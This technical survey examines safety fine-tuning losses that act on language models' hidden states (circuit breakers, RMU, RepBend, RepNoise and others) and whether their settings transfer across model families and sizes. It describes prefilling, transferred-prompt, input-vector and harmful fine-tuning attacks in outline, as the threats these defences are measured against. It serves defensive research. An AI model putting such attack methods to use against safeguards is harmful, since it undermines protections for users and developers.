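# Transfer of hidden-representation safety regularisers across model families, scales and training data

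## What hidden-state regularisers are and what it means for a recipe to transfer

A hidden-state regulariser is a term in a language model's training loss that acts on the model's internal vectors, whereas ordinary training acts only on the text the model produces. Researchers add such terms during safety fine-tuning, which trains a model to decline harmful requests while still answering others. Each published method has a recipe that specifies the loss weights, the layers to act on, the mix of training data, the learning rate and the number of steps. Researchers usually choose these settings using one or two models. Someone who wants to protect a different model must keep these settings, compute new ones by some rule, or search again.

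### Hidden states and layers

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Meta's eight-billion-weight Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B has 28. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then processes each position separately. The layer adds its results to the vector it received and passes the sum to the next layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats.

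The hidden state is the vector that the model holds for one token after a given layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) writes it as $h^{(\ell,t)}(x)$, where $\ell$ is the layer, $t$ the token position and $x$ the input. Researchers mostly compare hidden states. They may run the same sentence through a model before and after training and measure how far the vectors moved. They may also average the vectors over many prompts of one sort, subtract the average over another sort, and treat the difference as a direction. The refusal direction, for example, is the average hidden state when a model refuses minus the average when it complies.

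The same layer number refers to different relative positions in models of different depth. Layer 16 is halfway up a model with 32 layers but a fifth of the way up a model with 80. Many papers therefore give relative depth, which is the layer index divided by the number of layers.

### Why put a loss on hidden states

In safety fine-tuning, developers usually pair harmful requests with refusals and adjust the weights until the refusal becomes the likely continuation. The loss depends only on the output text. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that the model learns to start refusing but keeps the internal states from which it would write a harmful answer, so an attacker who gets past the opening refusal can still reach them.

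In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer ("Sure, here's...") and lets the model continue. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 12.4% of test requests when Zou and colleagues asked directly and to 84.9% when they prefilled the answer. After they trained the model with circuit breakers, their method for pushing the hidden states on harmful text away from their original direction, the prefilled figure dropped to 3.3%.

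That comparison is between a model and the same model after more training, so some of the gain could come from the extra data. An ablation by Chua and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the hidden-state terms. They trained each model with losses on output text only (refusals for harmful prompts, plus a penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs on benign ones), then compared this with training that added two hidden-state terms. With the added terms, the average attack score on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.233 to 0.120, and refusals of safe prompts fell from 6.5% to 3.5%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the attack score fell from 0.400 to 0.173 and refusals of safe prompts from 9.6% to 2.6%.

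### The general loss and what it leaves open

Stripped of detail, the methods minimise a sum of this shape:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{change}}(D_{\text{harmful}}, S) + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(D_{\text{retain}}, S)$$

$D_{\text{harmful}}$ is the harmful set, which contains the examples whose hidden states the designer wants to change. $D_{\text{retain}}$ is the retain set, on which nothing should change, and $S$ is the set of target layers, whose hidden states are used to compute the loss. The change term shrinks as the hidden states on harmful examples move where the designer wants them, for instance towards the refusal direction. The preservation term grows when the hidden states on harmless examples drift. The loss weight $\lambda$ sets how much the preservation term counts relative to the change term. If $\lambda$ is too small, the change also affects harmless prompts,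 and if it is too large, the response to harmful prompts barely changes.

Actual losses usually have more terms. Chua and colleagues add up four, and *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) adds up five, each with its own weight. Some of the preservation terms act on output probabilities instead of hidden states.

The formula leaves many choices open. The weights can change during training, as in circuit breakers, where the change term starts with all the weight and ends with the same weight as the preservation term. The target layers are chosen separately from the layers whose weights training may alter. Zou and colleagues compute the loss at layers 10 and 20 but place LoRA adapters (small added matrices that are trained while the original weights stay fixed) in layers 0 through 20. Token positions also vary. Circuit breakers act on the whole harmful exchange, including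 both the user's and the assistant's text, while Wertheizer and colleagues use only the last token of the prompt. The formula also leaves open the two data sets, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps.

Recipes leave out some choices. Wertheizer and colleagues compared the public circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B with a copy they had retrained. On a standard set of chat questions, 75% of the public model's answers continued into invented turns of conversation, and none of the copy's did. They attributed the difference to a changed end-of-text marker in the tokenizer settings, which a list of loss weights and layers would not include.

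### Attack success, over-refusal and garbling

Attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that get a harmful answer, but not all papers compute it that way. Chua and colleagues average a judge's marks on a scale from 1 to 5, then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. A model that answered every attack with a bland, general warning (a mark of 2) would therefore score 0.25 without giving a single harmful answer.

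Over-refusal is the refusal of safe requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the standard test. It contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, such as a question about how to build a weapon in Minecraft, and 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. OR-Bench is a similar but larger collection, and its "Hard" subset has 1,320 prompts.

Garble rate is the share of benign requests that the model answers with incoherent text. Wertheizer and colleagues introduced it as a named metric for this kind of defence. They measure it on OR-Bench Hard with a detector that combines a trained gibberish classifier with simple checks, such as whether one token makes up more than a quarter of the answer.

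The other two measures can miss a garbled answer. In one of their examples, a Mistral model with circuit breakers answered the OR-Bench prompt "Explain how to construct a compelling fictional narrative that may resemble a deception" with the word "reverse" twice and then "pink" over and over. A simple refusal test of the kind Röttger and colleagues tried looks for openings such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It finds none here, so it classifies the answer as "not refused". Manual labelling with their scheme would not obviously help, since its only labels are full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. On an attack prompt, the same output would count in the model's favour because it contains no harmful instructions. A model that produced only garbled text after training would therefore score 0% attack success and 0% over-refusal.

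Something close to this happened when Wertheizer and colleagues retrained circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B:

| Measure | Original model | After circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Success of attacks built on other models | 1% | 0% |
| Refusals on OR-Bench Hard | 66.0% | 17.4% |
| Garble rate on OR-Bench Hard | 0% | 77.1% |
| Refusals on XSTest | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| MT-Bench (chat quality, out of 10) | 6.42 | 6.24 |

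The share of OR-Bench prompts that got a coherent, willing answer fell from 34% to between 5.5% and 22.9%, depending on how many garbled answers the refusal test also counted as refusals. Without the garble row, this drop would be hidden, because no attacks succeeded and there were far fewer needless refusals. The chat benchmark score hardly changed, so the damage seems to be mostly on borderline prompts, which are safe requests that resemble harmful ones.

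This is better evidence about the measurement than about circuit breakers as published, because the retraining targeted layers 18 to 30 instead of the original 10 and 20. The garble figures also need care, because the same paper gives 22.1% for circuit breakers on Mistral in its main results and 83.1% beside its examples. When Chua and colleagues retrained the method on Llama-3.1-8B with the original layers, refusals of safe prompts and chat quality stayed about the same.

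Other scoring rules err in the opposite direction. The judge in that study is instructed to count content-free replies as refusals. Under this rule, Qwen-2.5-7B trained with a second hidden-state method, RepBend, was scored as refusing 100% of the safe prompts, and its chat score fell from 0.824 to 0.100. The model could have declined every prompt or produced incoherent text, and the label does not distinguish the two. Zou and colleagues also deliberately grouped these outcomes for models with circuit breakers, counting an answer as a refusal if it contained refusal phrases or if its text was improbable enough to suggest breakdown.

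Some newer work judges coherence separately from refusal. The judge in *INSEP* (2026) gives each reply separate yes-or-no labels for whether it refuses, whether it is coherent, and whether it directly attempts the request. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), the judge first sets aside as invalid any reply that loops, becomes incoherent or has no meaningful content.

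### What can change, and three grades of transfer

Model families differ in tokenizer, pre-training text and refusal training, and often in number of layers. Moving to a new size within one family, such as from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.1-70B, keeps most of these the same but changes the depth and width. The training data can also change while the model stays the same. When Wertheizer and colleagues swapped one source of borderline prompts for another in an otherwise identical run on Mistral-7B, the garble rate rose from 0% to 29%. A move from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen-2.5-72B changes both family and size, so if the recipe failed, nobody could tell from that run alone which change caused the failure.

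Successes differ too, in how much the person applying the recipe had to find out anew.

Fixed-value transfer reuses the same hyperparameters on the new model. Chua and colleagues list one set of loss weights (10 for preserving outputs on benign prompts and 1 for each of the other three terms), one learning rate and 4,000 training steps. Training with these settings cut the average attack score from 0.430 to 0.092 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.632 to 0.133 on Qwen-2.5-7B, and reduced refusals of safe XSTest prompts on both. Identical settings are strong evidence of transfer only if the researchers chose them on one model before trying the other, because a search over both models together could also produce a single set.

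In fixed-rule transfer, a procedure chosen in advance computes the numbers for each model. The same study picks target layers this way. It scores each layer by how its harmfulness and refusal directions relate to each other, and trains on the four best. The rule selected layers 25 to 28 of 32 on Llama and 21 to 24 of 28 on Qwen, which are at nearly the same relative depth.

Retuned transfer means that the method works on the new model only after a new search for settings. The search requires more training runs, as well as test prompts for comparing settings, and those prompts can then no longer serve as an independent test. The search may still not find settings that work well. Chua and colleagues found that the Llama settings for circuit breakers had little effect on Qwen-2.5-7B, so they more than tripled both the loss multiplier and the number of steps, quadrupled the batch size and tried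 another pair of layers. The average attack score still fell only from 0.632 to 0.509.

The grade of transfer can differ between hyperparameters of the same recipe. Zou and colleagues used layers 10 and 20 on both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which is fixed-value transfer, but set the loss multiplier to 5 for Mistral and 10 for Llama.

Success on five models is therefore weak evidence that a recipe transfers unless we also know which settings were retuned for each model. Wertheizer and colleagues report success on five models from four families, using a target layer at 50% depth in all five. The other settings vary between models: the weight on the main change term runs from 0.5 to 2.0, the number of steps from 200 to 600 and the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.0002. Most of this is retuned transfer. They chose the 50% depth by comparing several depths on these same five models and keeping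 the one that worked on all of them, so the rule still needs to be tested on a sixth model.

Chua and colleagues also refer to five families and to transfer without architecture-specific tuning. They checked the geometry in all five, meaning the directions and the layer rule that depends on them. They trained and attacked models from only two of the families, Llama and Qwen, at two sizes each. For Mistral, Phi and Gemma, they showed that the rule picks a layer but did not test whether training at that layer would make the model safer.

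## The main training losses and their published settings

Most current hidden-state losses derive from three methods that appeared in 2024. RMU aims to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Circuit breakers aim to interrupt a harmful answer as the model generates it. RepNoise aims to protect a model from an attacker who has downloaded its weights and plans to retrain it. Later methods measured distance differently, added terms to the loss, or set more specific targets for the hidden states.

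In the formulas, $h$ is a hidden state in the original, frozen model, and $h'$ is the hidden state at the same token and layer in the model being trained. The subscripts "harm" and "keep" mark examples from the harmful set and the retain set.

### RMU and circuit breakers

RMU, which Li and colleagues published in 2024, picks a random direction before training and drives the hidden states on harmful text to one point along it:

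$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{change}} = \lVert h'_{\text{harm}} - c\,u \rVert_2$$

$u$ is the random unit vector, and $c$ is a large number that sets the target point's distance from the origin. The direction of $u$ carries no information that the later layers can use, so they cannot produce a useful continuation from it. Another, separately weighted term penalises any change in the hidden states on the retain set.

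The setting $c$ is awkward because hidden states have larger norms in some models than in others, so a value far outside the normal range in one model may be unremarkable in another. Zou and colleagues found that the RMU loss needs extensive tuning of $c$, and a later variant, Adaptive RMU, instead scales the target to the model's own hidden states. When Zou and colleagues tried the RMU loss on Mistral-7B, average attack success fell to 2.8%, against 7.0% for circuit breakers, but chat quality on MT-Bench was lower (7.1 against 7.5). On Llama-3-8B the same loss did not converge. They were comparing a rival loss with their own and may have tuned it less, but this is still an early case of a hidden-state loss that worked on one model and failed on another of similar size.

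Circuit breakers need no random target. The change term looks only at the angle between the new hidden state and the old one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{change}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h'_{\text{harm}}, h_{\text{harm}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} = \lVert h'_{\text{keep}} - h_{\text{keep}} \rVert_2$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the loss stops pushing the new state away from the old one once they are at right angles. The loss doesn't specify a replacement answer, which helps explain why these models often start producing nonsense. In one example that Zou and colleagues analysed, a Mistral model began a harmful answer, then switched to meaningless text before revealing any harmful information.

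The weights on the two terms change at each step $t$ of a run of $T$ steps:

$$c_{\text{change}} = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right), \qquad c_{\text{keep}} = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

With $\alpha = 10$ and 150 steps, the weights are 10 and 0 at the start, 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and 5 and 5 at the end, always adding up to $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ from Mistral's 5 to Llama's 10 doubles the whole loss without changing the balance between its terms. The optimiser Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which mostly cancels a factor shared by both terms, so tuning $\alpha$ alone is unlikely to have much effect.

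The balance shifts with the model because only the retain term depends on the length of the hidden-state vectors. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1, whereas the retain term is a distance and grows with vector length. If a model's hidden states are ten times as long, the same proportional drift makes the retain term ten times as large, and it may then dominate at settings that worked elsewhere. Circuit breakers therefore still have the dependence on scale that made RMU's $c$ hard to set, even though they don't use $c$ itself.

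Both models trained for 150 steps with a batch size of 16, which took 20 minutes on one GPU. Zou and colleagues chose the settings using ready-made attack prompts from the validation split of HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They also built a version for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, which accepts images. For that model they kept $\alpha$ at 5 but computed the loss at layer 16 and put LoRA adapters only in layers 14 to 16. Its language model is also from the Mistral-7B line, so they changed the layers for a new task even within the same model family.

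The training data also differed between the two text models. An uncensored model wrote the harmful requests and answers. Llama-3 refuses most such requests, so its hidden states on them may not be the ones that lead to harmful text. For Llama, the team therefore added harmful answers with the request removed, and put extra refusals in the retain set. Without these answers, average attack success was 5.8% instead of 2.5%. Without the extra refusals, it was 0.6%, but MT-Bench fell from 8.0 to 7.7. Mistral's data had neither addition, because its developers had not trained it to refuse.

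The retain set for both models also includes the XSTest prompts, so a low refusal rate on XSTest after this recipe is weak evidence that the models rarely refuse harmless requests. On 500 harmless requests from real ChatGPT users, refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama.

### RepBend

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, went back from angles to distances and used four terms:

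$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h'_{\text{keep}} - h_{\text{keep}} \rVert_2 \;-\; \alpha \lVert h'_{\text{harm}} - h_{\text{harm}} \rVert_2 \;-\; \beta\,\overline{\cos}(A) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}$$

The first term holds hidden states in place on safe text, which includes harmful prompts followed by refusals. The $\alpha$ term pushes hidden states on harmful answers away from their old values. The $\beta$ term takes a set $A$ of new hidden states on harmful prompts, some followed by harmful answers and some by refusals, and rewards a high average cosine between every pair, to gather them into one refusal-like direction. The term doesn't specify which direction is refusal-like, so presumably the other states gather around the refusals in $A$, which the first term holds in place. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's next-word probabilities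 on safe prompts have moved from the original's.

The $\alpha$ term has no floor. A circuit breaker stops pushing at a right angle, but RepBend can always lower its loss by moving the harmful states further away, so the number of steps partly decides how strong the intervention is. Yousefpour and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for 300 steps and Llama-3-8B for 450. All other settings were the same for both:

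- The weights were $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.3$.
- The push on harmful answers used layer 20 through to the last layer, and the first term used every layer.
- The learning rate was 0.00001, the batch size 16, and the LoRA adapters had rank 16 and covered all linear layers.
- The data came from three sources, with 10,000 samples from each: WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, which contain harmful and harmless prompts, and UltraChat, which contains ordinary conversations.

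To find these settings, they tried values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for each of the three loss weights, along with three batch sizes, three learning rates, four run lengths, and early, middle or late layers. The full grid would take 13,500 runs per model, so they presumably covered only part of it. They warn that the method is sometimes sensitive to its settings, especially the loss weights, and that finding good ones takes real effort. For Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-14B, they kept the same loss weights and layers and tuned only the learning rate and the number of steps.

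The open-ended push may have damaged one of the two original models. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) tested the released RepBend models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The Llama version scored 49.1%, against 75.4% for the original model, and some of its answers began sensibly but turned into repeated word fragments. The Mistral version scored 42.2%, slightly above its original. Both versions used the same loss weights, but Llama was trained for 50% longer. The Llama result is hard to reconcile with that of Yousefpour and colleagues, whose average over eight benchmarks, including GSM8K, fell only from 67.1 to 65.9 on Llama. A 26-point drop on GSM8K alone would have lowered that average by 3.3 points, so either the other scores rose or the two teams tested the models differently.

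### The triplet loss and its claim to contain the others

Simko and colleagues wanted a push that knows when to stop. They borrowed the triplet loss, a standard tool in face recognition, which compares an anchor with one example it should resemble and one it should not. The loss is zero once the anchor is nearer to the first than to the second by a chosen margin. Their version has one such term for each data set:

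$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(d(h'_{\text{harm}}, \bar h') - d(h'_{\text{harm}}, h_{\text{harm}}) + m_h\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(d(h'_{\text{keep}}, h_{\text{keep}}) - d(h'_{\text{keep}}, \bar h') + m_b\big)$$

$\bar h'$ is the average of the new harmful states in the batch, and $d$ is a distance. The harmful term pulls the harmful states towards their average and moves them away from their old positions. The retain term keeps harmless states near their old positions and away from the harmful average. Neither circuit breakers nor RepBend pushes harmless states away from that average. The total loss is $\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} + \beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}$.

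The settings for Llama-3-8B were $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, with margins of 500 for harmless states and 1,500 for harmful ones. Training ran for 1,100 steps on layers 20 to 31, using 10,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful samples and RepBend's learning rate, batch size and adapter rank. The distance is an equal mix of Euclidean and cosine distance. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, so the Euclidean part must supply nearly all of the distance needed to reach these margins. The margins therefore depend on the scale of this model's hidden states. In a model whose hidden states have much smaller norms, the ReLU might never switch off, and the loss would keep pushing the states much as RepBend does.

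The paper presents circuit breakers and RepBend as special cases of this loss. For circuit breakers the argument is short. Remove the attraction to the average, use cosine distance ($1 - \cos$) from the old state, and set the margin to 1. The harmful term becomes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(0 - (1 - \cos(h'_{\text{harm}}, h_{\text{harm}})) + 1\big) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h'_{\text{harm}}, h_{\text{harm}})\big)$$

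which is the original change term. The retain terms match less exactly, because Simko and colleagues square the distance and Zou and colleagues do not. A squared distance pulls harder the further a state has drifted, while a plain distance pulls equally hard everywhere, so the same weight has a different effect in the two versions.

RepBend fits more loosely. The proof omits RepBend's KL term, although the full triplet loss also has one. It also requires a margin so large that the ReLU never reaches zero and so has no effect. Finally, it replaces the average cosine between pairs of vectors with the average cosine to their mean. For $n$ vectors of length 1 whose mean is $\mu$, the first is $(n\lVert\mu\rVert^2 - 1)/(n-1)$ and the second is $\lVert\mu\rVert$. Both are highest when all the vectors coincide, but their gradients differ before that point. Two lines of the printed proof also have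 their signs reversed. Code that followed those lines would pull harmful states back towards their old positions and spread them apart, so the main text is a safer basis for an implementation.

The claim therefore holds for the shape of the losses, but it doesn't show how to convert one method's weights into another's. An ablation gives a rough idea of what a margin adds. Simko and colleagues trained a RepBend-like version with margins and attacked it by optimising the input vectors directly, using six attack configurations for each of 41 harmful requests. According to the StrongREJECT classifier, which scores how harmful an answer is, the attacks succeeded on three requests, compared with 16 for the released RepBend model. The two models also differed in data, distance measure, KL weight and number of steps, so the margin can't explain the whole improvement. Against the full triplet loss,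 which adds extra repulsion, the attacks succeeded on five requests.

Simko and colleagues then reused the Llama settings unchanged on Mistral-7B. With the triplet loss, 14 of the 41 requests succeeded, compared with 17 for circuit breakers. Under HarmBench's classifier the order reverses, with success rates of 97.6% for the triplet loss and 85.4% for circuit breakers. They noticed that this classifier tends to score an answer by its opening words even when the rest is incoherent, which may account for some of the gap. They also concede that Mistral may need its own tuning.

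### Latent adversarial training

All the losses so far use hidden states that ordinary text produces. Latent adversarial training instead disturbs the hidden states on purpose and trains the model to behave well anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}}\big(\theta,\; h + \delta\big)$$

An inner search looks for the disturbance $\delta$ to the hidden states, no larger than $\epsilon$, that most damages the model's answer. The outer step then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model still gives the safe answer. The loss is on the output text, so this is not strictly a hidden-state regulariser. It still adds settings that depend on the model, such as the layer to disturb and the size of $\epsilon$, which again has the units of that model's hidden states.

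Simko and colleagues combined their triplet loss with an idea from 2024 work by Casper and others. A safety-trained model refuses plain harmful requests, so its hidden states on them may not resemble those of a successful attack. To produce harder examples, they insert a small linear module at a random layer between 0 and 20 and train it to make harmful answers likely. They replace the module every 30 steps and take 30% of the harmful states from it. On Llama-3-8B, this reduced successful input-vector attacks from five to two out of 41 when scored by StrongREJECT, but the success rate rose from 65.9% to 75.6% when scored by HarmBench's classifier. Training took up to 12 hours on one H200 GPU, compared with 20 minutes on an older A100 for circuit breakers.

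### RepNoise

The attacker that Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, had in mind does not write clever prompts. He has the weights and fine-tunes them on harmful answers, and the defender can do nothing once the weights are out. Their defence tries to remove the information that such training would build on:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{keep}} + \beta\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \alpha \log \ell_{\text{harm}}$$

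$\ell_{\text{keep}}$ is the ordinary next-word loss on harmless answers. $\ell_{\text{harm}}$ is the same loss on harmful answers, computed from every layer's vectors. The minus sign makes training increase it, and the logarithm keeps it from dominating the other terms. $\ell_{\text{noise}}$ measures how far the vectors on harmful answers are from random Gaussian noise, using maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two samples through the similarities within each and between them and is zero when their distributions match. The vectors are each layer's output before the model adds it to the running sum, because Rosati and colleagues found that the sums are too similar from layer to layer. A mask leaves out the question, so the model can still understand a harmful request and refuse it.

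The paper's main equation puts $\alpha$ on the noise term and $\beta$ on the harmful-answer term, but its algorithm does the reverse. The published values are $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, and the paper describes $\beta$ as the amount of noising in its sensitivity tests, so the algorithm's version, given above, must be correct. Following the equation with these values would make the noise term a thousand times too strong.

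Rosati and colleagues tuned the method on Llama-2-7B-chat, using one pass through 10,000 questions that each had a harmful and a safe answer, a batch size of 8 and a learning rate of 0.00002. Their grid had 630 combinations, made up of five values of $\alpha$, six of $\beta$, seven learning rates and three run lengths. They also used the same model for a second task, continuing toxic text, with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 4$ and four passes through 351 samples. The noise weight, $\beta$, was 4,000 times as large for this task as for the first.

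The good region of that grid is small. After a strong attack, fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful samples, the undefended model had an average harmfulness score of 0.73 out of 1, and the defended one 0.12. Changing a single setting undid a large part of the gain or all of it:

| Change to the RepNoise recipe | Harmfulness after the attack |
|---|---|
| Published settings | 0.12 |
| Learning rate doubled to 0.00004 | 0.74 |
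| Two passes through the data | 0.78 |
| $\beta$ raised to 0.01 | 0.38 |
| $\beta$ lowered to 0.0001 | 0.75 |

Changing the random seed could have the same effect. Of three seeds tested against this attack, one gave 0.11 and the other two gave 0.75 and 0.77, no better than no defence. The published settings did not reliably reproduce the published result even on the original model, so a single run on a new model, whether it succeeds or fails, would not show whether the settings are sound.

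For Llama-2-13B-chat and four Qwen 1.5 models, Rosati and colleagues ran a new search over 30 combinations for each model. The best learning rate was 0.001 for all five models, 50 times the original. The best $\beta$ stayed at 0.001 for Llama-2-13B-chat and was 0.25 for the Qwen models.

### Losses that preserve or reshape one structure

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data, such as maths problems, can unintentionally weaken its refusals. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) traced part of this to drift in the refusal direction. They computed the direction at each layer by comparing activations at the last prompt token for malicious and benign requests, then scaled it to length 1. When they repeated this during fine-tuning, they found that the direction turned steadily away from its starting position, fastest in the first epoch. The drift grew with depth in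 Llama-2 and Llama-3 but was greatest in the middle layers of Qwen2.

Their method, ProCon, adds one term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$. With $r_\ell$ for the refusal direction at layer $\ell$, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha \sum_{\ell}\sum_{j} \left| r_\ell^{\top} h'_{\ell,j} - r_\ell^{\top} h_{\ell,j} \right|$$

The product $r_\ell^{\top} h$ measures how far the hidden state extends along the refusal direction. The loss penalises changes in this value at every layer and every token $j$ of the target answer. Hidden states can still move in all other directions, which leaves room to learn the new task. The basic version uses no set of harmful examples and does not train the model to unlearn anything.

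Du and colleagues report that an $\alpha$ of 0.1 or 0.2 usually reduces the drift without hurting the new task. Values of 1 or 2 make the model even safer but reduce task performance. Their improved version mixes in 1,000 safety examples and applies a strong constraint early, when the drift is fastest, before returning to ordinary fine-tuning. The formula sums over layers instead of averaging, so an 80-layer model would incur two and a half times as many penalties as a 32-layer one at the same $\alpha$. It is therefore unclear whether 0.1 suits a much deeper model, even though the range worked on three models from two families.

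Safety Anchor is narrower still. It fixes the hidden states of the final layer on a few prompts and leaves the other layers unconstrained.

AnchorRep, the method of Wertheizer and colleagues, looks outside the model. Attackers often build a prompt on one model and use it on another, which works better if the two represent requests in similar ways. The method therefore trains the model to make its hidden states less similar to another model's. The two models may have hidden states of different widths, so neither a cosine nor a distance will do. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the problem by comparing relations between prompts. Run the same $n$ prompts through both models, put the hidden states in the rows of two matrices $X$ and $Y$, and subtract each column's average. In its simplest form,

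$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top} Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \,\lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is 1 if the two models arrange the prompts in the same pattern, up to rotation and overall size, and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. Because overall size drops out, this term avoids the scale problem that affects RMU's $c$ and the triplet margins. It depends on the batch instead. With few prompts and wide hidden states, even unrelated matrices score close to 1, so a smaller batch changes what a given loss weight does.

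HARC, from Chua and colleagues, uses two hidden-state loss terms to link the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones to the refusal direction in the same model. The link is meant to ensure that a prompt the model represents as harmful also moves it towards refusing.

### How many models each recipe started from

Circuit breakers, RepBend and the triplet loss were first tested on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B or both, and RepNoise was first tested on Llama-2-7B-chat. These models all have 32 layers, so "layer 20" and "about 60% of the way up" refer to the same layer in each. The four papers' main experiments therefore can't show whether to choose layers by number or by relative depth in a deeper or shallower model.

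| Recipe | Models in the original tuning | Layers in the loss | What differed between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 2: Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | 10 and 20 | Loss multiplier, training data |
| RepBend | 2: Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | 20 to last for the push, all for the retain term | Number of steps |
| Triplet loss | 1: Llama-3-8B | 20 to 31 | Nothing; reused as it was on Mistral-7B |
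| RepNoise | 1: Llama-2-7B-chat | All | New search for each later model |
| AnchorRep | 5, from four families | One, at 50% depth | Loss weight, learning rate, number of steps |
| HARC | Up to 4: Llama and Qwen, two sizes each | Four, chosen by a score | Layer numbers |

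## Setting loss weights and learning rates on a new model

Even with the same recipe, a loss weight can have a different effect on a new model because the terms it balances may change in size. This often happens because the new model's hidden states have larger or smaller norms.

### Why the same weight strikes a different balance

The cosine between two vectors does not depend on their length, while the distance between them grows in proportion to length and the squared distance grows with its square. In an invented example, a typical hidden state has length 10 in model A and 100 in model B. In both models, training has turned the harmful states until their cosine with the originals is 0.5, and the retain states have drifted by 5% of their length.

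| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a typical hidden state | 10 | 100 |
| Change term (cosine) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Retain term as a distance | 0.5 | 5 |
| Retain term as a squared distance | 0.25 | 25 |

With a weight of 1 on the distance, the retain and change terms are equal in model A, but in model B the retain term is ten times the change term. Restoring this balance in model B requires a weight of 0.1, or 0.01 if the recipe squares the distance.

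The ratios are the same for gradients, which drive training, as for loss values. When a hidden state moves by a small fixed amount, its cosine changes in inverse proportion to its length. Hidden states in model B are ten times as long as in model A, so the cosine's gradient is a tenth as large. The gradient of a distance is the same in both models, and the gradient of a squared distance is ten times as large in B. The retain term's gradient therefore grows relative to the change term's by a factor of 10 if the retain term uses distance, or 100 if it uses squared distance.

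If both terms are squared distances, the common factor cancels, as long as any fixed length in the loss, such as a margin or a target point, scales with the hidden states.

Averaging can have an even larger effect. For example, Wertheizer and colleagues call one of AnchorRep's terms a mean squared error but give its formula as a squared length. A hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 entries, so code that averages over the entries gives a value 4,096 times smaller than the formula does. A published weight is therefore usable only with the code it came from.

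### Adaptive RMU

RMU has a fixed length of this kind, the number $c$, which sets how far its target point lies from the origin along the random direction $u$. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, studied what happens when $c$ doesn't fit the model. They ran RMU on Zephyr-7B, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, once at each layer from 3 to 31, with $c$ fixed at 6.5.

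Up to layer 10, the hidden states on hazardous text had norms below 6.5. Training raised the norms to about 6.5, and the loss converged. From layer 11 on, the norms were already above 6.5. They stayed the same during training, the loss did not converge, and the model kept much more of its hazardous knowledge. Dang and colleagues conclude that $c$ must exceed the norm of the harmful states.

They also offer a derivation. They replace the later layers with a linear approximation $J$ and solve for the best $c$:

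$$c = \frac{\lVert J(\hat h - \epsilon)\rVert}{\lVert J u\rVert}\,\cos\big(Ju,\; J(\hat h - \epsilon)\big)$$

$\hat h$ is the average harmful state and $\epsilon$ a small error. They take this to mean that a larger $c$ goes with closer alignment between the harmful states and $u$. The argument is odd, because "best" here means the $c$ that changes the later layers' output least, and unlearning presumably needs that output to change. Their measurements are better evidence for the link between $c$ and alignment. At layer 7, as they raised $c$, the cosines between the harmful states and $u$ rose until most were close to 1, and accuracy on hazardous questions fell faster. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, also fell, so $c$ has an upper limit too.

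Adaptive RMU replaces $c$ with a multiple of the length that each harmful state had in the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{change}} = \big\lVert h'_{\text{harm}} - \beta\,\lVert h_{\text{harm}}\rVert\, u \big\rVert_2^2$$

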